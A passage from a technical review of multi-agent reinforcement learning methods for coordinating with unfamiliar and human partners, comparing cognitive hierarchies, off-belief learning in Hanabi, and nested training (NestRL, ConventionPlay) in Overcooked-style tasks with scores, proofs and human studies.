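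No people took part in any of these tests. The best hierarchy score with the human proxy, Clone Bot, is 16.59 out of 25, but Clone Bot is not an easy partner. Hu and colleagues report that it averages only 21.01 with a copy of itself. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of proxy. When Dizdarević and colleagues tested a level-4 off-belief agent with their newer proxies, it averaged 21.04, more than four points above its score with Clone Bot, and other-play averaged 13.91. They didn't test a level-k agent, so SyKLRBR's performance with those proxies is unknown.

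A later study, *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), reports more than 200 Hanabi games between expert human players and two agents trained on human data. It left out the level-k and off-belief agents on the grounds that the comparison would be unfair, since they don't directly use such data. That is reasonable for the study's own question, but the games therefore don't show whether a hierarchy can replace human data.

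### Why the cognitive hierarchy did worse

Level 5 of the cognitive hierarchy scored 1.27 points lower with Clone Bot than level 5 of the synchronous level-k hierarchy, and it scored lower with every other partner too. The two differ only in the partners they train with.

Cui and colleagues state that the weights follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2, leaving out level 0. They report that level 5 plays 37% of its games with level 1, 37% with level 2, 20% with level 3 and 6% with level 4. These figures don't match the stated distribution, which gives level $j$ a weight proportional to $2^j/j!$, or 33%, 33%, 22% and 11%. The reported figures fit a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, shifted up by one level. Its weights are proportional to $1/(j-1)!$ and come to 37.5%, 37.5%, 18.8% and 6.3%.

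The discrepancy probably made little difference to the results. The average partner level is 1.95 under the reported weights and 2.11 under the stated ones. Either way, at least two-thirds of games are with level 1 or level 2 partners, which score only about 4 and 16 points in self-play, respectively.

Cui and colleagues suggest that such partners make hints unreliable. A level-1 partner learned the game with someone who ignored hints, so it had no reason to choose them carefully. Suppose that 37% of partners name the color of a card whether or not it is playable, that the rest do so only when it is, and that both kinds give this hint equally often. If the card is playable with probability 3/10 to begin with, then after the hint the probability is

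$$0.37 \times 0.3 + 0.63 \times 1 \approx 0.74.$$

An agent that always played the card would be wrong about one time in four, and the third mistake ends the game. With SyKLRBR's weights, if only levels 0 and 1 hint carelessly, playing the card would be right with a probability of about 0.99. Uncertainty about the partner also gives an agent less reason to hint, because a hint uses up a token and the partner may not draw the intended conclusion from it. Agents in the cognitive hierarchy therefore get less practice at both giving hints and acting on them.

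The Hanabi result fits poorly with the theory. Experiments suggest that people are mostly shallow reasoners, but training for a population of shallow reasoners produced a worse partner for an agent that imitates people.

### The puzzle of level 5

The scores with Clone Bot at each level make the problem plainer.

| Level | Sequential level-k | Synchronous level-k | Cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
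| 1 | 3.03 | 3.70 | 4.21 |
| 2 | 7.64 | 9.95 | 9.26 |
| 3 | 8.80 | 13.38 | 13.10 |
| 4 | 12.33 | 14.09 | 13.59 |
| 5 | 13.03 | 15.86 | 14.59 |

In laboratory games, people typically take one or two steps of reasoning. If Clone Bot plays like such a person, its best partner should be at level 2 or 3, and higher-level agents should do worse. Instead, scores rise with each level in all three hierarchies. Cui and colleagues stopped at level 5, so nobody knows whether or where the scores peak.

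The most likely explanation is that levels counted from random play don't correspond to steps of human reasoning. A person playing Hanabi for the first time already knows that both players want to build the stacks, that a hint is supposed to help, and that the partner will probably do something sensible next turn. The agents have to learn all of this one level at a time. The level 1 agent learns to use the facts in a hint, but its training partner moves at random. Level 2 is the first to train with a partner that responds to hints, and level 3 is the first to train with one that gives them deliberately. Self-play scores in the synchronous hierarchy rise from 3.95 at level 1 to 14.97 at level 2 and 20.00 at level 3, then by only 2.29 over the next two levels. The first three levels seem to learn mostly the basics of play.

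Off-belief learning gives a rough way to check this. Its first level uses no conventions, but unlike level 1 of a level-k hierarchy, it expects its partner to play well from the current turn on. Hu and colleagues report that it scores 20.92 in self-play and 13.56 with Clone Bot, close to the 20.00 and 13.38 of synchronous level 3. Its second level scores 16.03 with Clone Bot, about the same as synchronous level 5. If people naturally start as sensible players without conventions, level 5 of the Hanabi hierarchy is perhaps only one or two human steps above that starting point, which would not be puzzling. This conversion is only suggestive, because agents with similar scores may still play differently.

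Hu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect slow progress. In a turn-based game where both players see everything, a cognitive hierarchy generally needs as many levels as the game has moves to find the best way to play. Each level plans assuming its partner will play at a lower level for the rest of the game, so good plans spread backward from the final moves only gradually. Two-player Hanabi games last about 65 turns in the human data that Dizdarević and colleagues released. The level-k agents clearly don't need 65 levels to play well, but some of their improvement between levels 3 and 5 may come from better planning, which has nothing to do with how deeply people reason about each other.

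From level 3 to level 5, the synchronous agents gained 2.48 points with Clone Bot, 3.11 with Color Bot and 1.26 with Rank Bot. Color Bot and Rank Bot neither imitate people nor belong to the hierarchy, which suggests that the level 5 agents are stronger players in general. A stronger player does better with nearly any competent partner, so the gain with Clone Bot is weak evidence that level 5 matches the depth of human reasoning in particular.

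Clone Bot may also appear to reason more deeply than the people it imitates. Many players on a gaming site have learned habits from earlier games, such as playing a card as soon as another player gives a hint about it. Following a habit requires no steps of reasoning, but a hierarchy that starts from random play may need several levels to produce the same behavior. Experience likewise looked like deeper reasoning in the later rounds of Nagel's game.

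Synchronous training makes it less clear what a level means. Level 5 learns from a level-4 partner that starts out almost random and improves throughout training, rather than from a finished player, so the number 5 describes its place in the training scheme better than a chain of five inferences. But a level can't be only a place in that scheme, since scores also rise with every level in the sequential hierarchy, where the partners are fixed.

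Designers therefore can't use laboratory estimates of depth to choose how many levels to train. Taken literally, the usual estimates would lead a designer to stop at level 2, where the agent scores 9.95 with Clone Bot. Three more levels add almost six points.

A better experiment would start the hierarchy from a level 0 that already plays sensible Hanabi without conventions. If the starting point explains the puzzle, scores with a human proxy should stop rising after a level or two. The off-belief results come close to this test and fit that prediction. With Clone Bot, the third and fourth levels together add only 0.73 points to the second level's score. In the three-player game, the score drops slightly, from 14.09 at the second level to 13.88 at the fourth.

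## Off-belief learning

Hu and colleagues introduced off-belief learning in 2021, using a level 0 that picks randomly among the legal moves. In an ordinary hierarchy, a level 1 player has no reason to give good hints, because it expects its partner to keep moving at random. An off-belief learner also treats past moves as random, so it reads no private meanings into hints, but it plans for a partner who will play sensibly from now on.

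### Separating the past from the future

The method takes a fixed policy $\pi_0$ and computes a new one, $\pi_1$. On every turn, the player assumes that everyone has followed $\pi_0$ so far and will follow $\pi_1$ from now on.

Suppose a player has observed $h$. Many complete histories $s$, with different hidden cards, fit that observation. Let $B_{\pi_0}(s \mid h)$ be the probability of $s$ if all past moves came from $\pi_0$. The value of action $a$ is then

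$$Q(a \mid h) = \sum_s B_{\pi_0}(s \mid h)\,\bigl[r(s,a) + V^{\pi_1}(s,a)\bigr],$$

where $r$ is the immediate score and $V^{\pi_1}$ is the expected later score if everyone follows $\pi_1$ after this move. The new policy $\pi_1$ picks actions by the logit rule, with $Q(a \mid h)$ as the expected score and a small temperature $T$, which is the inverse of the precision $\lambda$.

When Ann plans a hint, she expects Ben to act sensibly on it. But Ben also follows $\pi_1$, so he will read the hint as if a random player had given it. Ann therefore looks for hints whose literal content will help him. The result is the best way to play using only grounded information.

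Level 0's habits matter much less here than in an ordinary hierarchy. In Hanabi, where both players see every move, a level 0 that prefers color hints to rank hints leads to the same $\pi_1$, provided its choices don't depend on the cards it sees. Even a random player's choices depend on them slightly, because a hint must point to at least one card. A hand with few different colors and ranks therefore allows fewer hints, which makes each one more likely. Fukushima and colleagues simulated such partners and found that this dependence lowered failure rates by only 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points compared with the literal prediction.

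### The light bulb and the barrier

Hu and colleagues illustrate the method with a small game. Alice sees a pet, which is a cat or a dog with equal probability, and Bob doesn't. Alice can turn a light on, leave it off, quit for 1 point, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet. Unless Alice quits, Bob then either quits for 0.5 points or guesses the pet, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong.

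In self-play, the pair learns a code for the light and scores 10. But "on" means dog in some training runs and cat in others, so agents from different runs score 10 about half the time and −10 the rest.

We find the off-belief policy by starting with Bob, who moves last. He assumes that Alice chose at random, so he learns nothing from the light. A guess is worth 0 on average, so he quits for 0.5. If the barrier is gone, he sees the pet and guesses correctly. Alice knows that Bob will play this way, while an ordinary level-1 Alice expects him to choose at random among his three options.

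| Alice's move | Expected score with a random Bob | Expected score with an off-belief Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Light on or off | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| Quit | 1 | 1 |
| Remove the barrier | −4.83 | 5 |

The ordinary level-1 Alice quits, while the off-belief Alice gives up points to remove the barrier. Level-1 off-belief agents found this solution in all ten training runs and scored 5 with each other.

Hu and colleagues report that the higher levels of a cognitive hierarchy went straight to private light codes without removing the barrier. That result probably depends on how they trained the levels. An exact level-2 Alice, certain that she faces a level-1 Bob, would remove the barrier because that Bob also guesses correctly when he sees the pet. However, a level-2 Bob who is certain that Alice always quits has no basis for interpreting the light, so training can teach him an arbitrary code.

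Repeating the off-belief step should change nothing in this game, since a level-1 Alice has no reason to use the light differently for cats and dogs. In practice, the higher levels differed between runs. A level-1 Alice rarely uses the light, so estimates of what it means are noisy, and Bob needs very little evidence to start guessing, because guessing beats quitting once he thinks one pet is more than 52.5% likely. If he wrongly estimates a 0.53 probability of a dog when the light is on, he guesses dog. Alice can then earn 10 by turning the light on for a dog, which starts a private code between them.

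### When the result is unique

Self-play can settle on many different conventions because each player's best policy depends on the other's. What Bob should do when the light goes on depends on when Alice turns it on, which depends on what Bob will do. Off-belief learning removes this circularity by fixing Bob's interpretation of the light in advance.

For a given $\pi_0$ and $T$, there is exactly one $\pi_1$. The proof works backward from the last turn, where the value of each action depends only on $\pi_0$ and the rules because nothing follows. On the turn before, the value also depends on the last-turn choices, which are already settled, and so on back to the start. The proof requires a game of limited length in which one player moves at a time. It also requires a $T$ above zero, so that tied actions get equal probabilities.

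A similar argument shows that two players using $\pi_1$ score at least as well together as two using $\pi_0$, apart from a small allowance for $T$:

$$J(\pi_1,\pi_1) \;\geq\; J(\pi_0,\pi_0) - \frac{t_{\max}\,T}{e},$$

where $t_{\max}$ is the maximum number of turns and $e \approx 2.718$. Imagine two players who follow $\pi_0$ up to some turn and $\pi_1$ afterward. If they switch one turn earlier, every move before the switch still came from $\pi_0$, so the player's belief is correct and its choice is at least as good as before, up to the randomness that $T$ adds. Moving the switch back to the first turn gives the result. Ordinary level-k has no such guarantee for two players at the same level.

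In games with simultaneous moves, the designer must also put the players in an order and hide the earlier choice from the later player. Suppose the two cooks must choose different jobs and level 0 picks onions 60% of the time. If Ann comes first, Ben assumes she probably picked onions, so he does the dishes. Ann expects this and fetches onions, and they score 1. Two ordinary level-1 cooks would both do the dishes. But a laboratory that puts Ben first gets the opposite roles, so Ann from one laboratory and Ben from the other would choose the same job. The parties must therefore also agree on the order.

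A unique policy can also perform poorly. In the lever game with one lever worth 0.9 and nine worth 1, the player who comes second expects their partner to choose at random, so they pick one of the nine. The player who comes first expects this and does the same. Their average score is 1/9, as in an ordinary hierarchy, while players trained with other-play choose the 0.9 lever and score 0.9.

With neural networks, uniqueness holds only approximately. Wolski and colleagues tested whether differences in code affect cross-play, but only for other-play, and they leave the question open for off-belief learning.

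### Training on imagined hands

Exact calculation is impossible in Hanabi, so Hu and colleagues train two networks for each level. The first is a belief model, which watches games played by $\pi_0$ and learns to predict a player's hidden hand from everything that player has seen. The second is the policy. It learns from games between copies of itself, with one change to how it scores its moves:

1. On its turn, the agent chooses a move, and the real game continues as usual.
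2. The belief model draws a hand that the agent might be holding if all past moves had come from $\pi_0$.
3. The program makes the same move in an imagined game with that hand.
4. The partner replies in the imagined game, using the current version of $\pi_1$.
5. The agent updates its estimate for the move using the points scored in the imagined game and the estimated value of its next turn there.

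Suppose Ann names Ben's second card as green, as in the earlier example, and that she has in fact begun to do this only when the card is playable. In ordinary training, Ben would find that playing the card always works and would learn the convention. Here, the imagined card is playable only 3 times in 10, whatever Ann's real habits are, so playing it blindly usually fails. (Simply giving an agent the literal probabilities as an extra input wouldn't achieve this, since it could still learn private conventions and ignore them.)

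An off-belief agent also cannot learn to exploit a frozen partner's odd reactions, as an agent can in sequential level-k training. It uses the lower-level policy only to interpret past actions and never trains with it as a partner.

### How conventions grow

For level 2, level 1 takes the place of $\pi_0$, and the process repeats. Each level interprets hints as if the level below had given them. Hu and colleagues traced where the first conventions come from, and Fukushima and Puphal used the gap between expected and actual failure rates to measure how conventions develop.

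- Level 1 plays mostly cards whose color and rank it knows. To get a card played, it often needs two hints, and it first names whichever attribute makes it more likely that its partner will have a playable card.
- Level 2 takes advantage of that habit. A color hint on the newest card now means "play it", and such plays fail about 50 percentage points less often than literal information predicts. Higher levels barely improve on this.
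- Level 3 relies more on hints overall, but the card's position in the hand is still the best guide to which plays beat the literal odds.
- At level 4, the best guide is whether the card has received a single color hint and nothing else.
- At level 5, it is whether the player knows the card only by color. The meaning now lasts better if the player does something else first. For such delayed plays, failures are 41 points below the literal prediction, compared with 17 at level 2.

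The absence of a hint also gains meaning. When level 1 plays a new card that has received no hint, the play fails 14 points more often than the literal odds predict. Level 1 assumes that its partner hints at random, but the partner tends to point at playable cards, so cards without hints are less likely to be playable than level 1 assumes. At level 5, the same kind of play fails 24 points less often than predicted, perhaps because the agent expects its partner would have intervened if the card were dangerous.

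In an ordinary hierarchy, agents at the first few levels are still learning the basics, so their hints are a poor foundation for conventions. In off-belief learning, the level-2 agent can build on hints that a competent player chose for a reason.

The next table shows average scores from the off-belief study, with the same test partners as before. The last two columns, from Fukushima and colleagues, show how many plays in self-play were expected to fail based on literal information and how many actually failed.

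| Level | Self-play | Cross-play | Color Bot | Rank Bot | Clone Bot | Expected failures | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.21 | 10.83 | 13.56 | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 18.74 | 15.99 | 16.03 | 15.4% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 20.68 | 15.61 | 16.54 | 19.1% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 21.78 | 14.46 | 16.76 | 22.3% | 2.5% |

Cross-play stays within 0.4 points of self-play at every level, so the runs end up with nearly the same conventions. From level 2 to level 4, however, scores rise by 3 points with Color Bot and fall by 1.5 with Rank Bot. The agents are settling on a convention in which color hints mark playable cards, and this suits some unfamiliar partners better than others.

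Level 4 does best with Clone Bot, the human proxy, but its lead over level 3 is within the margin of error. The slight drop after level 2 in the three-player game is also too small to be meaningful. In three-player cross-play, level 4 scores 23.02, far above other-play's 17.36.

### Compared with human play

Fukushima and Puphal compared the five levels with people's games from hanab.live. They sorted plays into 21 situations and measured the gap between expected and actual failures in each. In the situations where people and agents use similar conventions, level 1 differs from people by 15.9 percentage points on average and level 2 by 4.1. The higher levels are not significantly closer to people than level 2 is. The one step of inference that level 2 adds to level 1 seems to account for most of the similarity between people and these agents.

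The biggest difference between people and the levels is the *finesse*, a convention that none of the levels learned, in which a hint about one card tells the partner to play a different card. When people played a card that no hint had touched, right after a color hint on another card, 69.6% of the plays should have failed based on literal information, but only 5.7% did. Level 5 rarely makes this kind of play and gains little when it does. Level 1 hints at a card because of that card, so a higher level that interprets hints as level 1's has no reason to consider a different card. More levels probably wouldn't help. When Fukushima and Puphal tried to describe human play as a Poisson mixture of the five levels, the estimate of $\tau$ reached the highest value they allowed, because in most situations people relied on conventions more than any level did.

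These are practiced players using a taught system, so the comparison doesn't show how well a beginner would do with level 2. The finesse may come from years of shared experience rather than deeper reasoning during the game.

### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

Dizdarević and colleagues' 2025 challenge tests agents with proxies for the same community. Researchers register their experiment in advance and get a single run of 1,000 games through an online interface, so they can't tune an agent to the proxies. They can train on a small set of released human games, including 1,858 two-player games. In a separate part of the challenge, agents predict human moves.

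The proxies predict 63% of the moves in human games they haven't seen, and they give hints about as often as people do. The main two-player results are:

| Agent | Human data | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxies playing each other | Full data set | 22.76 | 23 |
| Best response to an imitation model | Full data set | 22.59 | 23 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to an imitation model | Released games | 19.41 | 20 |
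| Other-play | None | 13.91 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a language model | Written conventions | 9.91 | 0 |

(The language model played only 100 games and is well behind current ones.)

Off-belief learning did better than an agent trained with a model of the released games, but worse than one trained with a model of all 101,096 games. The second agent had an advantage because the proxies also started as imitation models of that data. Still, off-belief learning seems to help more than about 2,000 human games would, and less than 100,000 would.

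Level 4 was the only off-belief agent in the challenge, and it played only the two-player game, so we can't tell from the results which level suits these proxies best. It predicted human moves less accurately than a simple imitation model trained on the released games, with an average error of 1.33 compared with 0.86 (the proxies score 0.54). Evidently, an agent can work well with human-like partners without playing much like them.

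The proxies may also be easier partners than the people they represent. Fukushima and Puphal trained a plain imitation model on 1,700 of the released games. It kept the common color-hint convention but lost the finesse completely. They didn't test the challenge's own proxies, which may have kept the finesse because they learned from far more games and had further training. If those proxies lost it too, the score of 21.04 overstates how well level 4 would do with experienced people.

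Direct evidence of how well off-belief agents play with people is missing. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* reports games with human players, but none included off-belief agents. In those games, the two agents trained on human data did better with unfamiliar partners than human experts did, which is a high standard for off-belief learning to meet without human data.

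### Costs

Off-belief learning needs a simulator that can start from any position the belief model generates and compute what each player would see from it. This is easy for a card game with known rules but much harder for a physical task, or for any task in which designers can't list what might be hidden from the agent.

Each level also needs its own belief model, and the levels have to be trained in order. Hu and colleagues used 40 processor cores and four or five graphics processors to train a policy. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single run up to level 6 in the two-player game, or level 4 in the three-player game, takes more than 240 hours.

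They also found a simpler way to get high cross-play scores. With training runs of more than 40 hours, ordinary self-play with a large bonus for unpredictable moves scored higher in two-player cross-play than all three versions of off-belief learning they compared. Off-belief learning is therefore hard to justify if the only goal is for agents from separate runs to work together. The stronger argument for it is its performance with human-like partners, which cross-play scores can't measure.

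The method also gives an agent no way to revise its assumptions about a partner. A level-4 agent interprets every hint as if a level-3 agent had given it, even after its partner has repeatedly used hints in another way. People often adjust to each other within a single game, and Hu and colleagues think agents will need fundamentally new methods to do the same.

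## Partners that adapt to the agent

People change how they play in response to their partner, but an agent that has practiced only with fixed policies has had no chance to learn to handle this. Two projects from 2026 prepare agents for such partners with short hierarchies. Level 0 follows a fixed convention, such as always making the same dish, instead of moving at random. Level 1 learns to follow whatever convention its partner uses. Level 2 trains with partners that adapt to it, so it has to learn when to choose the convention itself.

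### Why designers have to assume something

No learning method can guarantee cooperation with every partner that might adapt to it. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, proved this for games that two players repeat many times. One of their examples uses these scores, which both players receive:

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays safe |
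|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent plays 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

A partner might play 1 until the first mismatch and then play safe forever, a strategy called *grim trigger*. An agent that always plays 1 earns 2 per round with this partner. But another possible partner does the same with action 2, and the agent can't tell the two apart before its first move. However the agent randomizes that move, it will mismatch one of the two partners at least half of the time, so its long-run average with that partner is at most 1.5.

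If the partner had a short memory, it would eventually forget the mistake, and an agent could learn to cooperate with it. Loftin and Oliehoek consider this assumption too strong, so they also examine *open-ended* partners, who always leave some way back to full cooperation. Cooperation can still fail with these partners. Suppose the partner predicts that the agent will play 1 for the next $n$ rounds and then switch to 2. The partner plays safe for $n+1$ rounds and then starts playing 1 only if the agent hasn't switched. Playing 1 for one more round would have been enough, but the partner chose the number of rounds to make this agent fail.

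Such a partner must be able to predict the agent and fit its behavior to the agent's weaknesses, which a colleague is unlikely to do. The theorem therefore means that a designer must assume something about how partners adapt, not that cooperation with people is hopeless.

Assuming that adaptive partners are sensible does not guarantee that an agent can cooperate with them. *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek, 2023) proposes a model of "socially intelligent" agents, which each learn well from their own results and cooperate well with each other. But *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) proves that a newcomer can still fail to cooperate with a population of such agents. Its members might begin every game with a sequence of moves that only they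 know, and switch to a cautious strategy if the other player gets it wrong.

An agent from outside the group can learn the handshake by watching members play each other. The number of recorded games it would need to copy them completely grows exponentially with the length of a game, because each move can depend on everything that came before. Loftin and colleagues show that the agent needs far fewer if it imitates a member only until the pair's average play is close to an efficient outcome, and then commits to that outcome. A partner that learns from its own results will either keep to that outcome or switch to one that is better for it.

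Loftin and Oliehoek suggested in 2022 using a cognitive hierarchy, which replaces some of this observation with an assumption about why partners adapt. A level 1 player adapts to fixed conventions and a level 2 player adapts to level 1 players, so no player has to learn from a partner who is also learning from it.

### Two followers, two leaders

Two cooks can make any of three equally good salads, but they have to choose the same one. A level-0 cook always makes the same salad. A level-1 cook waits to see which ingredient the partner picks up and then makes the matching salad. This works well with a level-0 cook, but two level-1 cooks wait for each other and make nothing.

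A level-2 cook who expects a follower should start on any salad right away. If the partner is a level-0 cook, the two match only one time in three, unless the level-2 cook notices the mismatch and gives way. Two level-2 cooks who both insist also match one time in three. A level-3 cook, expecting a leader, would wait again. As in the earlier example of onions and dishes, reasoning one step further reverses the best action, so an agent can't simply reason as far as possible.

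### Nested training in Overcooked

Biswas and colleagues trained a hierarchy like this, which they call NestRL, in a version of Overcooked with three salads. A counter divides the kitchen, and every salad needs one ingredient from each side. The cooks can't talk and have 40 time steps to deliver a salad. Each pair plays five episodes in a row.

Level 0 consists of three hand-written programs, one for each salad. Every level-1 agent trains with all three programs, and the level-2 agent trains with ten level-1 agents. The level-1 policies are fixed by then, but they still adapt during play because each action depends on what the partner has done. For the test, the researchers trained ten more level-1 agents and chose the training and test groups so that agents from one did badly with agents from the other.

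They also tested five existing methods for adapting to a partner. All five use networks with memory, but they differ in what the networks learn to predict about the partner. These methods usually train only with fixed partners, which here means level 0. The table gives the share of episodes in which each agent delivered a salad when paired with new level-1 partners.

| Method | Trained with level 0 | Trained with level 1 |
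|---|---|---|
| PACE | 56% | 83% |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% |
| LIAM | 50% | 70% |
| LIAMX | 35% | 92% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% |
| NestRL's own network | 63% | 82% |

Every method did better after training with adaptive partners, by 30 percentage points on average. The existing methods succeeded about 95% of the time with level-0 partners, so the agents in the first column could cook well. But training with level-0 partners produces a level-1 agent, so that column shows how followers perform with other followers. The rows don't rank the methods, because each method's agents played with level-1 partners from that same method.

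To see who led, the researchers recorded when each cook committed to a salad, meaning when it first picked up an ingredient of the salad the pair eventually plated. Level 1 committed second in 85.5% of episodes with level-0 partners, with a median delay of 5 steps. Level 2 committed before its level-1 partner in 79.6% of episodes, and when it did, the partner's first ingredient belonged to the same salad 84% of the time. Agents trained only with level 0 committed first in 23% to 46% of episodes.

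These figures leave out episodes in which no salad reached the plate, so they can't show how often both cooks waited until time ran out. In the remaining episodes, level 2 succeeded about as often when it followed (83.1%) as when it led (88.7%), and the difference could be due to chance. Leading probably helps mainly by reducing the number of episodes in which neither cook starts.

### Partners who can't make every salad

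In a larger kitchen with six salads, each level-1 partner could make only two of them. Choosing a salad no longer worked, because the partner might be unable to follow. Level 2 learned to *probe* its partner by picking up an ingredient, holding it and watching. Partners who could use that ingredient reached for one of their own after a median of 12 steps, compared with 29 steps for those who couldn't. Putting an ingredient on the shared plate is irreversible. In 97.5% of the episodes in which level 2 did this, its partner had already handled a suitable ingredient.

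NestRL succeeded in 77% of episodes in this kitchen, compared with 28% to 41% for the other methods. The other methods had trained only with level-0 partners here, so the gap reflects differences in both the training partners and the networks.

Probing within an episode seems to account for little of that success. In 87% of episodes, Level 2 started with an ingredient its partner could use, far more than the one-third expected from guessing, probably because it remembered the partner from earlier episodes. When its first ingredient was wrong, it switched to a suitable one 61% of the time, and only 21% of the episodes with such a switch succeeded, so about one in eight episodes that started with a wrong ingredient ended in a delivery.

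Without any training in the game, the language model GPT-6.1 succeeded in 89% of episodes with level-1 partners in the small kitchen, compared with 82% for NestRL. It was given a text description of the kitchen and a set of high-level actions. In the large kitchen, it succeeded in only 33% of episodes, although its success rate rose from 16% in the first episode with a partner to 46% in the fifth. A general reasoner such as GPT-6.1 can work out that it should lead a willing partner, but five episodes gave it little time to learn what its partner could do.

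### Twenty-five people

Biswas and colleagues then recruited 25 people online to play ten episodes in the three-salad kitchen with NestRL and ten with PACE. The pairs delivered a salad in 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE. NestRL's success rate rose over the five episodes of a round, while PACE's stayed about the same. On a seven-point scale, people rated NestRL more adaptive (4.42 compared with 2.56) and felt less rushed with it.

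The 27.6-point difference is large but imprecise. The reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 51 points, so some people must have done much better with NestRL and others no better or worse.

The comparison also changes two things at once. NestRL trained with adaptive partners and PACE with fixed ones. Both use the same basic network, but PACE also learns to identify its training partner and receives a small bonus for doing so correctly. With artificial partners, PACE improved from 56% to 83% after nested training, so the training partners are the more likely cause of the gap. Confirming this would require people to play with both versions of PACE.

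It's also unclear whether NestRL led people as it led level-1 agents. The published figures on who committed first cover only artificial partners, and people's ratings of how proactive the two agents were did not differ significantly. If NestRL did lead people, their preparation may have helped. Before the test, everyone played two practice rounds with scripted partners and read that a partner might prefer a particular recipe. Level-1 agents also train with scripted partners, so the practice may have taught people to wait and follow. People without this preparation might lead more often.

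### The theorem behind nested training

NestRL comes with a theorem that its agents don't develop private signals. The proof is sound for the definition it uses, but that definition is much narrower than the range of private codes that would confuse a person.

Two policies form a *joint solution* if each is a best response to the other. Two joint solutions $(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ and $(\sigma_1, \sigma_2)$ are incompatible if exchanging partners spoils at least one of the new pairs, $(\pi_1, \sigma_2)$ or $(\sigma_1, \pi_2)$. Biswas and colleagues define a signaling convention as a joint solution that relies on arbitrary behavior with no bearing on the task and is incompatible with every other joint solution.

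Their central assumption is that at least two partners are available at each level and that some single policy forms a joint solution with all of them. Let $V_j(\pi)$ be the score of policy $\pi$ with partner $j$ and $V_j^*$ the best score anyone can get with that partner. For $k$ partners,

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} V_j(\pi) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} V_j^*,$$

and the two sides are equal only if $\pi$ is a best response to every partner separately. Since the assumption guarantees that some policy achieves this, a policy that maximizes the average must achieve it too.

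If the learned policy $\pi$ forms joint solutions with both $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$, then swapping partners between $(\pi, \sigma)$ and $(\pi, \sigma')$ gives the same two pairs. The two solutions are compatible, so neither can be a signaling convention. This argument holds even if the lower levels aren't frozen, although Biswas and colleagues present freezing them as the safeguard.

The definition also covers only signals that work with a single partner. Suppose all ten level-1 agents happen to treat a step to the left as a request for the tomato salad. Level 2 could learn to use that signal, and it wouldn't count as a signaling convention even though a person wouldn't understand it. The theorem therefore rules out codes that only one partner understands, but not codes that a whole set of training partners shares.

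The assumption that one policy can match every partner often fails as well. Suppose one partner always chooses A, another always chooses B and a third always chooses C, and the agent scores a point for every match in five rounds. An agent that knows its partner earns 5. One that doesn't know can match the first choice only one time in three, so it earns at most 4.33 on average. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) makes the general point that an agent adapting to an unknown partner loses some reward that a specialist would earn. The assumption comes closer to holding in the kitchen, because a cook who waits a few steps can still deliver in time. But the training gives slightly less weight to later rewards, so waiting still lowers the return.

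Experiments support nested training better than the theorem does. Agents that learned together with a single partner delivered a salad in every episode with that partner, but in only 18.75% of episodes with partners from other runs. The six nested methods lost only 5 to 28 points when they moved from familiar partners to new ones. But the nested agents had ten training partners and the others had one, so the number of partners may matter as much as freezing them.

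### ConventionPlay

Biswas and colleagues wrote their three conventions by hand. ConventionPlay instead finds the conventions in a population of agents and then trains adaptive partners that each know only some of them. The procedure in the October 2026 version is:

1. Train 30 or 40 agents in self-play with different random seeds. These are level 0, and each follows the convention it happened to learn.
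2. Pair every agent with every other and record the scores in a cross-play matrix, $X_{ij} = J(\pi_i, \pi_j)$.
3. Group the agents into conventions based on this matrix.
4. For each level-1 agent, pick at random at least two conventions, but not all of them, and train it only with agents that follow those.
5. Train level 2 with all the level-0 and level-1 agents.

Suppose agents 1 and 2 score 10 when paired with themselves or each other, agents 3 and 4 score 6 in the same way, and every other pair scores 0. In the matrix, agents 1 and 2 each have the row (10, 10, 0, 0), and agents 3 and 4 each have (0, 0, 6, 6). One version of the method, called spectral clustering, groups agents with similar rows and so finds two conventions.

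The other version fits $X \approx ZWZ^{\top}$, where the matrix $Z$ records how strongly each agent belongs to each convention and $W$ is a diagonal matrix of the score each convention earns, here 10 and 6. This assumes that two agents with the same convention do well together, which isn't true when partners need different roles. For example, two cooks who both always fetch onions share a convention but do badly together. In both versions, the researcher has to choose the number of conventions.

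Knowing the conventions also helps when self-play finds some of them far more often than others. In a matching game designed to have this imbalance, Sriraman and colleagues chose a convention at random for each training game, then chose a partner that used it. The resulting agent scored up to 40% higher with test partners spread evenly across the conventions.

ConventionPlay trains its level-2 agent with a mixture of levels 0 and 1, as in a cognitive hierarchy, whereas NestRL trains its level-2 agent only with level 1, as in a level-k model. ConventionPlay's agent therefore can't assume its partner will follow, so it has to try a better convention and give up if the partner doesn't switch to it.

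### Gains with adaptive partners, costs with rigid ones

Sriraman and colleagues used three games in their tests. In the matching game, two players choose among eight actions for 20 rounds. In the rendezvous game, they move toward one of six landmarks and score if they meet there. In Task-Relay, they build an object together by one of five methods, passing it back and forth and changing tools, which takes time.

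The table shows average scores when every convention earns a different score, as a percentage of the highest score in the game. Rigid partners follow one convention, and adaptive partners can follow several but not all, so even a perfect agent couldn't reach 100%. Fictitious Co-Play, a common method, trains an agent with self-play partners and earlier, weaker versions of them. SyKLRBR is the method Cui and colleagues introduced in Hanabi, here with five levels. The ConventionPlay scores are for the version that uses spectral clustering.

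| Game | Partners | Fictitious Co-Play | SyKLRBR | ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
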